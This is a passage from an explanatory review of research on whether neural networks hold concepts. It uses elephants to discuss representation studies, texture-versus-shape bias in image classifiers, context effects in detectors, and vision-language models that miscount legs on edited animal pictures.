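| conceptual | different appearances of one thing | a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet | one internal state for the word, a description and a photograph |
| state of the world | things and facts about them | Othello-GPT's record of the board | keeping track of which elephant is at the waterhole |
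| principled | many facts under one rule | addition modulo 113 | working out new facts about elephants from a rule about mammals |

A feature is a direction in the space of a network's activations. Researchers at Anthropic found one that responded strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input was the bridge's name, a description in another language or a picture. When they forced the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This showed that the feature affected the model's answers rather than just correlating with the topic. An elephant feature that passed the same checks would be more than a texture detector, although it could still lack the links to other facts that the higher tiers require.

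The tiers describe models' capabilities rather than their usual behaviour. Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms, which work in parallel and vary greatly in quality. When a Claude model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum at around 92, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. In Othello-GPT, researchers found narrow rules for particular squares alongside the record of the board, and the model seemed to rely less on that record near the end of a game.

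Worse mechanisms can also override good ones. In studies of logical arguments, researchers found a circuit, a group of connected components, that followed an argument's form correctly. The model was still less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were implausible, because other mechanisms responded to the content. Similarly, a model might contain everything it needs to infer that elephants share an enzyme with all other mammals, but answer wrongly because a cruder association outweighs the inference. The answer alone would therefore not show whether the model has the concept or used it.

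### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks whose outputs were practically the same but whose internal organisation was very different. Each network draws a single picture by computing every pixel's colour from the pixel's position and its distance from the centre.

One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures much as people breed dogs. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose the ones they liked, and a program randomly changed the networks that had produced those images to make the next generation. Nobody set a target, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

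Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then took a second network with the same layers, started it from random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. After 100,000 steps, the two networks' pictures looked identical.

Since the only inputs are positions, the researchers could display each internal unit's activity as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared early, and different units corresponded to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only in the final output, after 12 layers of disorderly patterns.

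They then changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight controlled how wide the mouth opened and another made the skull wink, and the result still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing one weight distorted the picture and almost always broke its symmetry. A butterfly and an apple gave similar results. One weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side, whereas weights in the trained one often changed the stem, body and colour at once. The researchers chose which examples to illustrate, but they published the full set. The disorder also remained when they trained networks with a more standard type of unit.

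Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores what should be one piece of information, such as the shape shared by both sides of the skull, in several unconnected places. It is entangled because things that should vary separately affect one another. A fractured model of elephants might use separate parts of the network for elephants facing left and facing right, and in an entangled one, changing the ears might also change the background.

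The comparison shows that two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still have different internal representations. It is weaker evidence about what causes the difference. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical, and then face-like, long before they resembled a skull, so the evolved network inherited structure from a series of related pictures. People had also chosen those pictures, and people like symmetry. The trained network received only one picture and a loss that did not reward the ability to make the skull wink. Gradient descent itself may not be the cause either. In an earlier experiment, Woolley and Stanley used the same evolutionary method to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, and the resulting networks were much more bloated than the originals.

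### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a model that, unlike the skull networks, had something new to predict. They simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws, with varied masses, positions and speeds, and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data.

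To find out what the model had learned, they examined how it generalised from a small amount of new data. Their method, the inductive bias probe, trains copies of a model on many small invented tasks, each of which depends only on the true state of the world. It then checks whether the model's guesses about new inputs depend on that state too. When the possible states form a short list, two numbers summarise the result:

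respects state = P(same guess | same state)

distinguishes state = 1 − P(same guess | different states)

For elephants, the "state" would be the kind of animal. Researchers could randomly assign 0 or 1 to each kind, train the model on a few labelled photographs, and repeat with new assignments. A model that generalised perfectly by kind would always give two elephants the same number, so it would score 1 on the first measure. It would give an elephant and a rhinoceros the same number half the time, by chance, so it would score 0.5 on the second. A model that generalised by background could give different numbers to an elephant in a zoo and one on a savannah.

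For orbits, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues compared the model with an ideal learner that was given this state, and found only a weak tendency to generalise in the same way. They also trained the model further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point of its path. According to Newton, the force between masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r is:

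F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. The model predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions, they obtained a nonsensical law with no resemblance to Newton's. They also obtained different laws from different samples of solar systems, which suggests that the model had a collection of local rules and no single theory of gravity.

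However, Johannes Kepler also predicted orbits well without a law of force. The simulated planets did not pull on one another, so a geometric pattern was enough for the original task. The experiment shows that the model did not infer a law of force from the orbits, as Newton did, but it may still have learned something real. On Freeborn's account, it could understand the paths of planets to some degree while understanding little about the forces.

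Freeborn's orbit example shows how much can depend on what engineers build into a network. A network that fitted Mars's position in the sky directly to the date could fill in the gaps between Tycho Brahe's observations, but it gave no account of the orbit. When Freeborn built in Kepler's assumption that planets follow ellipses around the Sun, training gave a period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity, or departure from a circle, of about 0.096, close to the modern values of about 687 days and 0.093. Freeborn acknowledges that much of this success is due to Kepler's assumption.

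The probe also gave weak results for models of Othello, whose guesses depended more on which moves were legal than on the board itself. Earlier researchers had found a record of the board inside such a model. Both findings can be true, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues also found that models with better results on the probe did better when trained for new tasks that depended on the true state.

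### Small models, patchy people and a thin definition

The clearest evidence for fragmented understanding comes from small or narrow models. Drawing one skull does little to require a network to represent skulls in general, and defenders of broad training would expect a model trained only on orbits to keep relying on proxies. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might unify a representation. They report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. Its successor, GPT-4, succeeded with both.

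Kumar and colleagues add that better answers might only mean that the model has more patches, since the trained skull network's output was perfect even though the network was fractured inside. This is a fair warning, but it also means that good answers can't count for or against their hypothesis in large models. Evidence has to come from inside the models or from how they learn new things. The studies Beckmann and Queloz describe looked inside large models and found both general and crude mechanisms. Kumar and colleagues expect fractures to do most harm where data are scarce. Elephants are common in training data, so ordinary questions about them may be a poor way to find fractures.

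Human knowledge is patchy too. A physicist catches a ball without using Newton's equations, and would probably miss one thrown on the Moon. Freeborn counts such skills as real understanding and thinks much of human understanding is like this. If a network lacked the concept of an elephant because its understanding was fragmentary, most people might lack the concept too.

Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice when a rule of thumb is misleading them, override it and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. Kumar and colleagues make a similar point with the example of someone who realises that two maps show the same place. On this view, the main difference between people and networks is that people can join their fragments of understanding together. This may be a difference of degree, since Beckmann and Queloz mention features that track a model's confidence in its answers,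 which they regard as early signs of this kind of control.

Freeborn's conditions may also be too easy to meet. The program EQUATION, which computes how far an object falls from a single formula, seems to satisfy them once it has a fixed way of receiving times and reporting distances. Many people would deny that it understands anything. Freeborn says his definition is deliberately thin and isn't meant to capture the ordinary meaning of "understanding". He also recognises that the claim could become trivial if a system gets credit for work its users do, so he requires the links to be fixed and automatic.

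These restrictions exclude some cases, but not EQUATION. On Freeborn's account, "This network understands elephants" is therefore a weak claim until someone specifies the property and the changes under which the predictions hold. A classifier could understand, in his sense, whether a daylight photograph shows an elephant without having any information about whether elephants are mammals. Someone who thinks that having a concept requires inference and combination would say that the classifier lacks the concept. Freeborn could agree with them about everything the classifier does and disagree only about what to call it.

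## Which cues image classifiers use to call something an elephant

Whatever we call a classifier's ability, researchers can measure what it depends on by changing one property of a picture, such as its texture, outline or background, and checking whether the classifier's answer changes. The best-known result, from 2018, was that classifiers recognise animals more by their skin and fur than by their shape. Later experiments have revised this finding, and newer networks behave differently from the ones it was based on.

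### A cat with elephant skin

Convolutional networks could still name pictures after researchers had scrambled their large-scale structure, but they did badly on line sketches. These findings did not fit the view, which many researchers once held, that the networks combine edges into parts, such as ears and legs, and parts into whole shapes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested this view with pictures whose shape and texture matched different objects.

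They made these pictures by style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another. One picture has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a larger version of the ResNet-18 classifier, gave the label "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%. The next most probable labels were indri, a kind of lemur, at 26.4%, and black swan, at 9.6%.

The full test had 1,280 pictures in 16 categories, including elephants. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise that limited further processing by the brain. They then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. In total, 97 people took part in nine experiments, and ten of them did this one. The researchers scored people and networks in the same way:

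shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias is the share of answers that name an image's shape rather than its texture, excluding answers that name neither. It was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for three other networks.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested silhouettes and edge drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. But the networks were trained on photographs, not line drawings, and might have failed for that reason alone. The conflict pictures look more like photographs, but many were still hard for both people and networks to recognise, a weakness that later critics pointed out.

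### The same network with different training pictures

The preference for texture could have come from the design of the networks or from the pictures they learned from. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge had built versions of ResNet-50, called BagNets, that use only small patches of a picture and ignore how distant parts fit together. Geirhos and colleagues compared these with an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on a copy of ImageNet in which a program had repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The repainting mostly preserved the shapes but made the texture useless for predicting the label. The table shows how often each network, trained and tested on the same set, had the correct category among its five most likely answers.

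| Network | Ordinary photographs | Repainted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, patches of 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, patches of 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, patches of 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

In most photographs, a patch of 9 × 9 pixels is too small to contain an elephant's outline but can contain some of its skin. A network can therefore classify most ordinary photographs correctly without representing the outline, but it needs the outline to classify most of the repainted ones correctly.

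Training an ordinary ResNet-50 on the repainted pictures raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. Its top five answers also included the correct category for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, whereas a network trained on ordinary photographs scored only 16.4% on repainted ones by the same measure.

Both sides of the dispute can cite this result. Those who think that training finds the easiest cue to learn can point out that the network used texture for as long as texture was enough. Geirhos and colleagues ask, "If textures are sufficient, why should a CNN learn much else?" Defenders of broad training can reply that the same architecture learned a better cue once texture was no longer enough. These claims are compatible because they concern different training sets. However, the researchers already suspected that networks relied on texture, and they built a dataset in which texture did not help.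 Broad training is supposed to eliminate proxies that nobody has identified, and this experiment did not test whether it does.

### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies three faults in the design of the 2018 test. The "texture" in the pictures also included colour and fragments of shape. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture received more evidence for the texture category. People answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

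Burgert and colleagues also distinguish preferring a cue from relying on it. A network may follow texture when cues conflict because texture is more conspicuous in those images, but still recognise an ordinary elephant without it. To measure reliance, they took 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories and weakened one cue at a time. They cut pictures into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, or used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape too. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from a list of words instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

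| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| CLIP, trained on images and captions | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when most of the fine texture was removed, but only 28% when the images were cut into small pieces. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies on local shape, such as the edge of an ear or the curve of a tusk, and that this was mistaken for a texture bias in the 2018 test.

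The contrast between 80% and 28% is hard to interpret because, by the paper's measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces. Comparing people with networks is safer, because both received the same pictures. People did much better with small pieces than the basic ResNet-50 did, while CLIP did about as well as people.

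People also kept 97% of their accuracy when the large pieces were out of place. An animal with its head below its feet is still easy to name, so a network's ability to name it doesn't show that the network lacks the concept. The basic ResNet-50's failure with smaller pieces that were enough for people is more telling.

Modern training raised the same architecture's score on those pieces from 28% to 62%. Burgert and colleagues credit stronger data augmentation, which alters the training pictures at random, along with other improvements in training. They acknowledge that some of these alterations resemble the ones in the test, which may have helped. They also found that ResNet-50 relied more on colour when they trained it on medical images and more on texture when they trained it on satellite images.

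### What the conflict score hides

More recently, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticised the score itself in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They give the example of a picture that combines the shape of a keyboard with the skin of an elephant, in which the skin dominates so much that the keyboard is unrecognisable. A network that answers "elephant" has not shown a preference for texture, because the picture contains few other usable cues.

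Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in such pictures. Their agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. If people cannot agree on what a texture shows, it is hard to interpret a network's failure to choose it.

Shape bias also doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. One network might identify the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2%, and another might identify them in 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, although the second recognises ten times as much. Restricting the answers to 16 categories causes a related problem, because the highest-scoring of those 16 may not be the network's top answer overall. With all 1,000 ImageNet categories available, the convolutional networks in this study named the shape in an average of 4% of the conflict pictures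 and the texture in 21%, and usually named something else.

As an alternative, Kim and colleagues present shape and texture in separate pictures. They chose ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries. They then measure how high the correct label ranks among all the network's answers:

sensitivity = average of (1 / rank of the correct label)

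A correct label contributes 1 if it is ranked first and 0.25 if it is ranked fourth. The texture preference is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. For ResNet-50 it was 0.49, or almost no preference, compared with 0.77 on the older test. Among ResNet-50 models trained in different ways, the more accurate ones tended to be more sensitive to both cues.

This test separates the cues more cleanly, but it uses categories with one especially distinctive cue, whereas elephants have both a distinctive outline and distinctive skin. A network with no overall preference could still depend mainly on the skin to identify elephants.

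### Blurred pictures and captions

Repainting photographs is one way to encourage a network to use shape. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tried another, based on how children's eyesight develops. Newborns have blurred vision, weak colour perception and little sensitivity to faint contrasts. The researchers compiled decades of measurements of how all three improve with age and altered the training pictures to match, so that one training run corresponded to the first 25 years of life.

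A ResNet-50 trained normally on 1.5 million pictures had a shape bias of 34%. One version of the child-like training raised this to 70% and also increased accuracy slightly, from 63% to 65%. A stronger version reached 83% but lost about four percentage points of accuracy, and the strongest reached 90%. Much of the effect came from contrast. Simulating only the development of contrast sensitivity gave a shape bias of 73%, while simulating only the blur gave 41%. Strong contrasts mostly mark the outlines of objects and faint ones mostly carry texture, so a network that starts without the faint ones has to begin with outlines. When the researchers shuffled the stages of development, the network made fewer choices based on shape.

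The training objective can also change how much a model relies on shape rather than texture. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) compares ordinary convolutional classifiers with generative models, which learn to model the pictures themselves as well as or instead of their labels, and reports that the generative models rely much more on shape. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), adding language guidance to the training of image classifiers also shifted their choices markedly from texture to shape.

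Vision-language models rely on shape more than the classifiers of 2018 did, but less than people do. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025) measured shape biases from 53% to 74% when models chose from a list of categories. Different instructions could move the bias between 49% and 72%. Instructions have a limited effect on people too. When Geirhos and colleagues told a separate group of people to identify the texture and ignore the shape, the group's shape bias fell only to about 70%.

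All these percentages come from the conflict pictures or similar ones, so Kim and colleagues' objections apply here too. The large differences between training methods are more informative than a gap of a few points between a model and people.

Texture and shape are only two of the possible cues. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested seven other conflicts between cues, such as a photograph of one object with the name of another written across it. People chose the object over the word 67.5% of the time, while models within a single 2026 family ranged from 29% to 97%. For most of the conflicts, the preferred cue or the strength of the preference varied between models. Replacing the old claim that networks go by texture with an equally general claim about another cue would therefore be a mistake.

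### An elephant in the living room

A classifier can also depend on what surrounds an object. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) studied object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. They cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at different positions in a photograph of a living room. One of the strongest detectors of the time missed the elephant in many positions and in one position called it a chair. It also stopped detecting a cup and some books, and labelled a chair as a couch, even when the elephant did not touch them.

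To measure this effect on other objects, the researchers slid pasted objects across 29 pictures in steps of five pixels. At each position, they matched the detector's new boxes with its original ones by label and calculated how much the matching boxes overlapped. They counted a position as affected if the average overlap fell below a threshold, and with the threshold set at one half, 20.6% of positions were affected. Much of this happened because the pasted object hid something. The figure was 6.7% among positions where it covered no more than a fifth of any other object, and 4.5% where it covered nothing. These figures do not measure how often the detector missed the elephant.

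Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that the main cause may be interference between features. A detector classifies an object from a rectangular region, which also contains background, and each part of the network's internal map draws on pixels from an even wider area. They illustrated this with a partly hidden cat that a detector labelled a zebra. Blanking out everything outside the cat's box made no difference. When they also blanked out the parts of the box that did not belong to the cat, the label changed to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog", even though the cat's own pixels were the same in every version.

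The errors could also come from the unnatural edges that pasting leaves, or from unfamiliarity, since the training images may never have shown an elephant in a living room. But copying an object to another place in the same photograph also caused errors, so unfamiliar combinations cannot be the only cause. Tsotsos adds in Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* that people who are confused by a scene look again at the part that confused them, while these networks process a picture in a single pass.

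### Familiar and unfamiliar company

Detectors have improved greatly since then. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, tested newer models on objects in unusual company. They calculated how typical a pair of objects is from how often the two appear together in a large collection of photographs:

typicality = log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))] / −log P(a and b)

The top of the fraction is the quantity that Huh and colleagues' idealised learner acquires. Elephants and waterholes, which appeared together in 0.1% of scenes in the earlier example, have a typicality of 1.61/6.91, or about 0.23. Pairs that appear together less often than chance predicts have negative values, and some pairs, such as a toaster and a giraffe, never appear together.

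On real photographs, every type of model did worse, by 5 to 11 percentage points, when an object appeared alongside things it is not usually seen with. Training on more data of the same kind did not narrow the gap, which was 9.5 points for CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, and 11.0 for a similar model trained on about two billion. Real photographs of unusual pairs may differ from other photographs in other ways, such as being more cluttered, so Gairola and colleagues also generated artificial scenes in which they could choose the objects.

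People named the main object in these scenes correctly 98.3% of the time when it was alone and 97.3% when it appeared with things that never accompany it in the photographs. The accuracy of DINOv3, a recent classifier, fell from 98% to 67%. Since people could still recognise the objects, the difference came from the classifier. When the researchers retrained it on pictures with extra objects pasted in, it recognised 96% of the objects in unusual combinations, and 97% when the retraining pictures favoured unlikely combinations. Pasting, which Rosenfeld and colleagues had used to expose the problem, nearly removed it here. Some detectors barely had the problem even without such retraining. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from written descriptions, scored 93.3 on typical scenes and 92.4 on the strangest ones.

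Vision-language models can make similar mistakes. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) report in *ORIC* that GPT-5, a model from August 2025, found a computer mouse in a picture of an office but missed a prominent train. Across 1,000 questions about objects that were present but unexpected, it noticed the object 71% of the time. Some of these objects were small and so harder to find. Among large objects, GPT-5 noticed 84%, compared with 94% on an older test that did not select for surprising objects, so size explains only part of the difficulty.

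Context is still a useful cue. A grey shape in the distance is more likely to be an elephant on a savannah than in a car park, and people also take longer to recognise objects in unexpected places. Context becomes a shortcut when it outweighs clear evidence from the animal itself.

### Shape is also a cue

A network that classifies the conflict pictures by shape may still make little use of how an animal's parts fit together. It could score well on shape by detecting a trunk-like curve anywhere in the picture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) distinguishes sensitivity to the precise arrangement of parts from sensitivity to texture, which can look the same after the parts have moved.

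Lu and colleagues tested for this with scenes whose contents form a larger shape, as when the buildings and trees in a landscape together outline an animal. People recognise such shapes easily. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified 9% of them, ChatGPT-4o, a model from 2024, identified 15%, and the network with the strongest child-like training identified 36%. A ResNet-50 trained on restyled pictures, like the one that Geirhos and colleagues had raised to a shape bias of 81%, identified only 14% despite its high shape bias. Its internal representations still grouped the pictures mainly by scene.

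An answer based on texture also does not prove that the network lacks information about shape. Gavrikov and colleagues found that the part of a vision-language model that processes the picture passes on information about both shape and texture. The language part then usually assigns nearly all the probability to one answer. In one model, the shape and texture answers were the two most likely in only 17.7% of cases. A model could therefore represent the outline of a cat and still answer "elephant".

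For other cues, little of the information may reach the language part. Gavrikov and colleagues (2026) could make models follow written words over 98% of the time by asking them to, but instructions had much less effect on whether models used coarse or fine detail. Several of the cues that were hard to control with instructions were only weakly detectable in the data passed to the language part. Changing the input to the picture-processing part worked much better than giving instructions. These results suggest that the pictures contained the information but that the models discarded or obscured it early on.

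The evidence suggests that training on narrow data can produce a proxy, but not that the proxy is always the same or permanent. Training on different data made networks rely on shape instead of texture, and made them much less likely to fail when an object appeared beside things it is rarely seen with. This improves recognition, but a bronze statue can have the same outline as an elephant. People use outlines too and may briefly mistake the statue for an elephant, but they stop believing it is one once they learn it is bronze. An experiment in which a network only names what is in a picture cannot test whether it would do the same.

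## Whether current models look at the animal or recall its kind

A classifier only assigns a picture to a category, but we can ask a vision-language model how many legs the elephant in the picture has. The model could count the legs, or it could recognise an elephant and recall that elephants have four. Both methods usually give the same answer on ordinary photographs. To tell them apart, researchers use counterfactual images, which are pictures edited to change a usual property of a familiar thing, for example by giving an animal a fifth leg.

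### An extra leg on 91 animals

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) had one AI model list 100 well-known animals for their paper *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. A second model drew each animal from the side and then added a leg. The researchers checked the pictures by hand and kept 91 that clearly showed an extra leg, 23 of birds with three legs and 68 of mammals with five. They showed vision language models each picture in three sizes and asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

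They tested five leading models of early 2025. All five answered every question correctly on 66 unedited pictures of animals, logos, flags and game boards. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the animals with an extra leg.

| Model | Birds with three legs | Mammals with five legs | All animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
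| GPT-4.1 | 5.07 | 11.03 | 9.52 |
| o3 | 0.00 | 1.23 | 0.92 |
| o4-mini | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Average | 1.01 | 2.50 | 2.12 |

Of the wrong answers, 94% gave the animal's usual number of legs. This suggests recall, but every edit added exactly one leg, so a model that counted the legs but missed one would also have given the usual number.

The full test covered seven kinds of picture, including car logos with an extra ring and flags with a missing stripe. Average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of the answers were the ones the researchers had predicted from common knowledge. Knowledge about kinds can't explain all of these errors, because one set of pictures showed grids that the researchers had invented. The number of shapes in each cell followed a pattern, except in one cell. When models miscounted that cell, 56% of their wrong answers fitted the pattern. An expectation can therefore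 come from the rest of the picture as well as from memory.

### Backgrounds, reasoning and reminders

To find out what triggers the usual answer, Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from the pictures. For the animals, they used a program that cuts out objects. Across all seven kinds of picture, accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of usual answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. Writing the subject's name above the picture lowered accuracy by 4.49 points.

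Some of the models write out their reasoning before they answer. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as this reasoning got longer, then fell. The share of usual answers kept falling, so the longest reasoning more often ended in some other wrong answer. This is only a correlation, and the models may have reasoned longest about the pictures that were hardest for them.

Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and rely on the picture raised accuracy by only 1.87 points, and asking them to check their answers raised it by only 2.70. Models trained specifically to count did better, but still reached only 36.02%.

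### Larger tests in 2026

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PriVE-Bench, a collection of pictures paired with edited versions. On its counting questions, GPT-5 answered correctly for 93.2% of the original pictures and 15.1% of the edited ones. It gave the usual answer for 84.5% of the edited pictures. The researchers made the conditions deliberately hard by stating the usual fact in the prompt before the question and switching off extended reasoning where they could. The test therefore measures both how well a model looks at the picture and how well it resists a suggestion.

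The results also depended on which property had changed. When the edit removed an expected part of an object, GPT-5 still answered 57.7% of the questions correctly. When it altered a feature of a common manufactured object, GPT-5 scored 85.1%, higher than its 72.6% on the originals. On average, the eight models found counting the hardest of the five areas.

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, made 554 pairs of ordinary and edited pictures covering 379 subjects. The edited pictures include a rabbit with four ears and a giraffe with five heads. They tested 16 models without extended reasoning. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones. Claude Sonnet 5, a model from June 2026, had the highest score on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the edited ones.

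These edits often changed the count by more than one, so overlooking a single part would not always lead to the usual number. Even so, 77% of the errors on edited pictures gave the usual number. The models chose from four options, so random errors would have landed on any given wrong option about a third of the time. The 77% figure was similar when the models had to answer without options. This is better evidence of recall than the extra legs alone. Models were also more likely to give the usual number when a part was missing than when there was an extra one.

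The models made this mistake even when the question didn't name the animal. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced words such as "parrot" with "animal" in the questions, the results hardly changed. When they blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy on edited pictures rose by 4.3 points. Recognising the animal therefore seems to cause some of the errors, although an unblurred leg or feather can still reveal what the animal is.

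### A wolf with five legs

Newer models do better on these pictures. In *BaseRSI* (November 2026), Zhang, Dong and colleagues tested several on 128 questions from Vo and colleagues' benchmark. Qwen3.8-27B, a model with public weights, scored 74.7%, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 62.8% and GPT-6 Luna scored 50.8%. The five models of 2025 averaged 17.05%, but on the full set of questions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The questions covered logos and other subjects as well as animals.

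Zhang and colleagues examined a few pictures in detail, including a wolf with five legs. They gave the wolf picture to four models whose weights are not public, at various levels of reasoning effort. GPT-6.1 Terra answered "five" in all three of its runs. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna answered "four" in all 18 of theirs. For a large flightless bird with three legs, all four models answered "two" every time. The researchers had picked pictures that most methods got wrong, so these cases show that the error persists but not how common it is. They also did not test OpenAI's or Anthropic's strongest models.

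Their work on Qwen3.8-27B suggests two causes. The model divides a picture into pieces called image tokens, and 84 of them covered the wolf, including 36 for its legs. It answered "four" in all ten runs, and in one it described the animal as a normal walking dog. When the researchers changed the model to divide pictures more finely, so that 910 tokens covered the legs, it answered "five" in all five runs. With the wolf, then, the model had probably received too little detail and gave the usual number instead.

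A car with five rings in its Audi logo instead of four gave a different result. Even with four times as many tokens on the logo, the model answered "four" every time. The researchers then altered some of its weights to reproduce the effect of a written counting procedure that put direct observation ahead of the typical value. In a new set of 16 runs, the model was right every time, compared with none of 16 without this change. A finer view was not enough here because the model was still counting up to the number it expected. With both the extra tokens and the altered weights, its score on the 128 questions rose from 74.7% to 91.1%.

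Magnification doesn't help every model. When Sun and colleagues added an enlarged view of the relevant part to each picture, average accuracy on their counting questions fell by 3.1 points, but Claude Sonnet 4 gained 11.8 points across the five areas.

### Counts that the model holds but does not report

A model that gives the wrong number of legs may still have the right number inside it. Vo and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-OneVision, a small vision-language model in which a vision encoder turns a picture into numbers and a language model then produces the answer. They used a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a network's internal states. From the encoder's output alone, the probe told four-legged mammals from five-legged ones with 95.26% accuracy. The complete model scored 49.71%, no better than guessing, because it answered "four" for 99.43% of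 the pictures.

Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects. The probe shows that the encoder's output distinguishes the two sets of pictures. But telling two sets apart is easier than counting, and the probe may have used traces left by the editing. The researchers also cropped the pictures to show only the legs. The model then answered "four" less often (for 78.30% of the pictures), but its accuracy fell to 41.95%. Weakening the expectation did not make this model count correctly, so it may have been unable to use the encoder's information at all.

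Alzahrani and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input while producing an answer. In one model, the parts to be counted received 35.2% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong, and in another, 19.6% more. Artificially increasing this attention raised accuracy on edited pictures by an average of 3.3 points across 14 models. The models received no new information, so they must have been underusing some of what they had. Still, the gain is small next to the 42-point gap between ordinary and edited pictures, even though the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model.

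Examples in the prompt had a much larger effect. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed models up to 32 pictures of other animals, labelled with the correct number of legs, before they answered. The examples mixed ordinary and edited animals where possible. With 16 examples, the largest version of Qwen3-VL gained 29.4 points on edited animals and lost 6.3 points on ordinary ones. If the examples had only encouraged it to give unusual answers, it should have lost about as much on ordinary animals as it gained on edited ones. Examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, so this model could probably already count legs, though imperfectly.

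Vo and colleagues had found that examples did not help, and that some models' outputs expressed doubt that the examples were valid. The two studies used different models and different selections of examples, which may explain the disagreement. Wang and colleagues also found smaller gains in smaller models and report that examples help little when a model lacks the underlying visual ability.

### When recalling is the better bet

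Ignoring a count can be sensible if the count is unreliable. Suppose that one elephant picture in 1,000 shows an animal with five legs and the rest show four. Suppose also that a network's visual evidence indicates the wrong one of these two numbers 5% of the time, which is about the error rate of the probe. A network that always answers "four" is right 99.9% of the time, while one that trusts its visual evidence is right 95% of the time. If the evidence indicates five legs, the probability that the elephant really has five is:

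(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019

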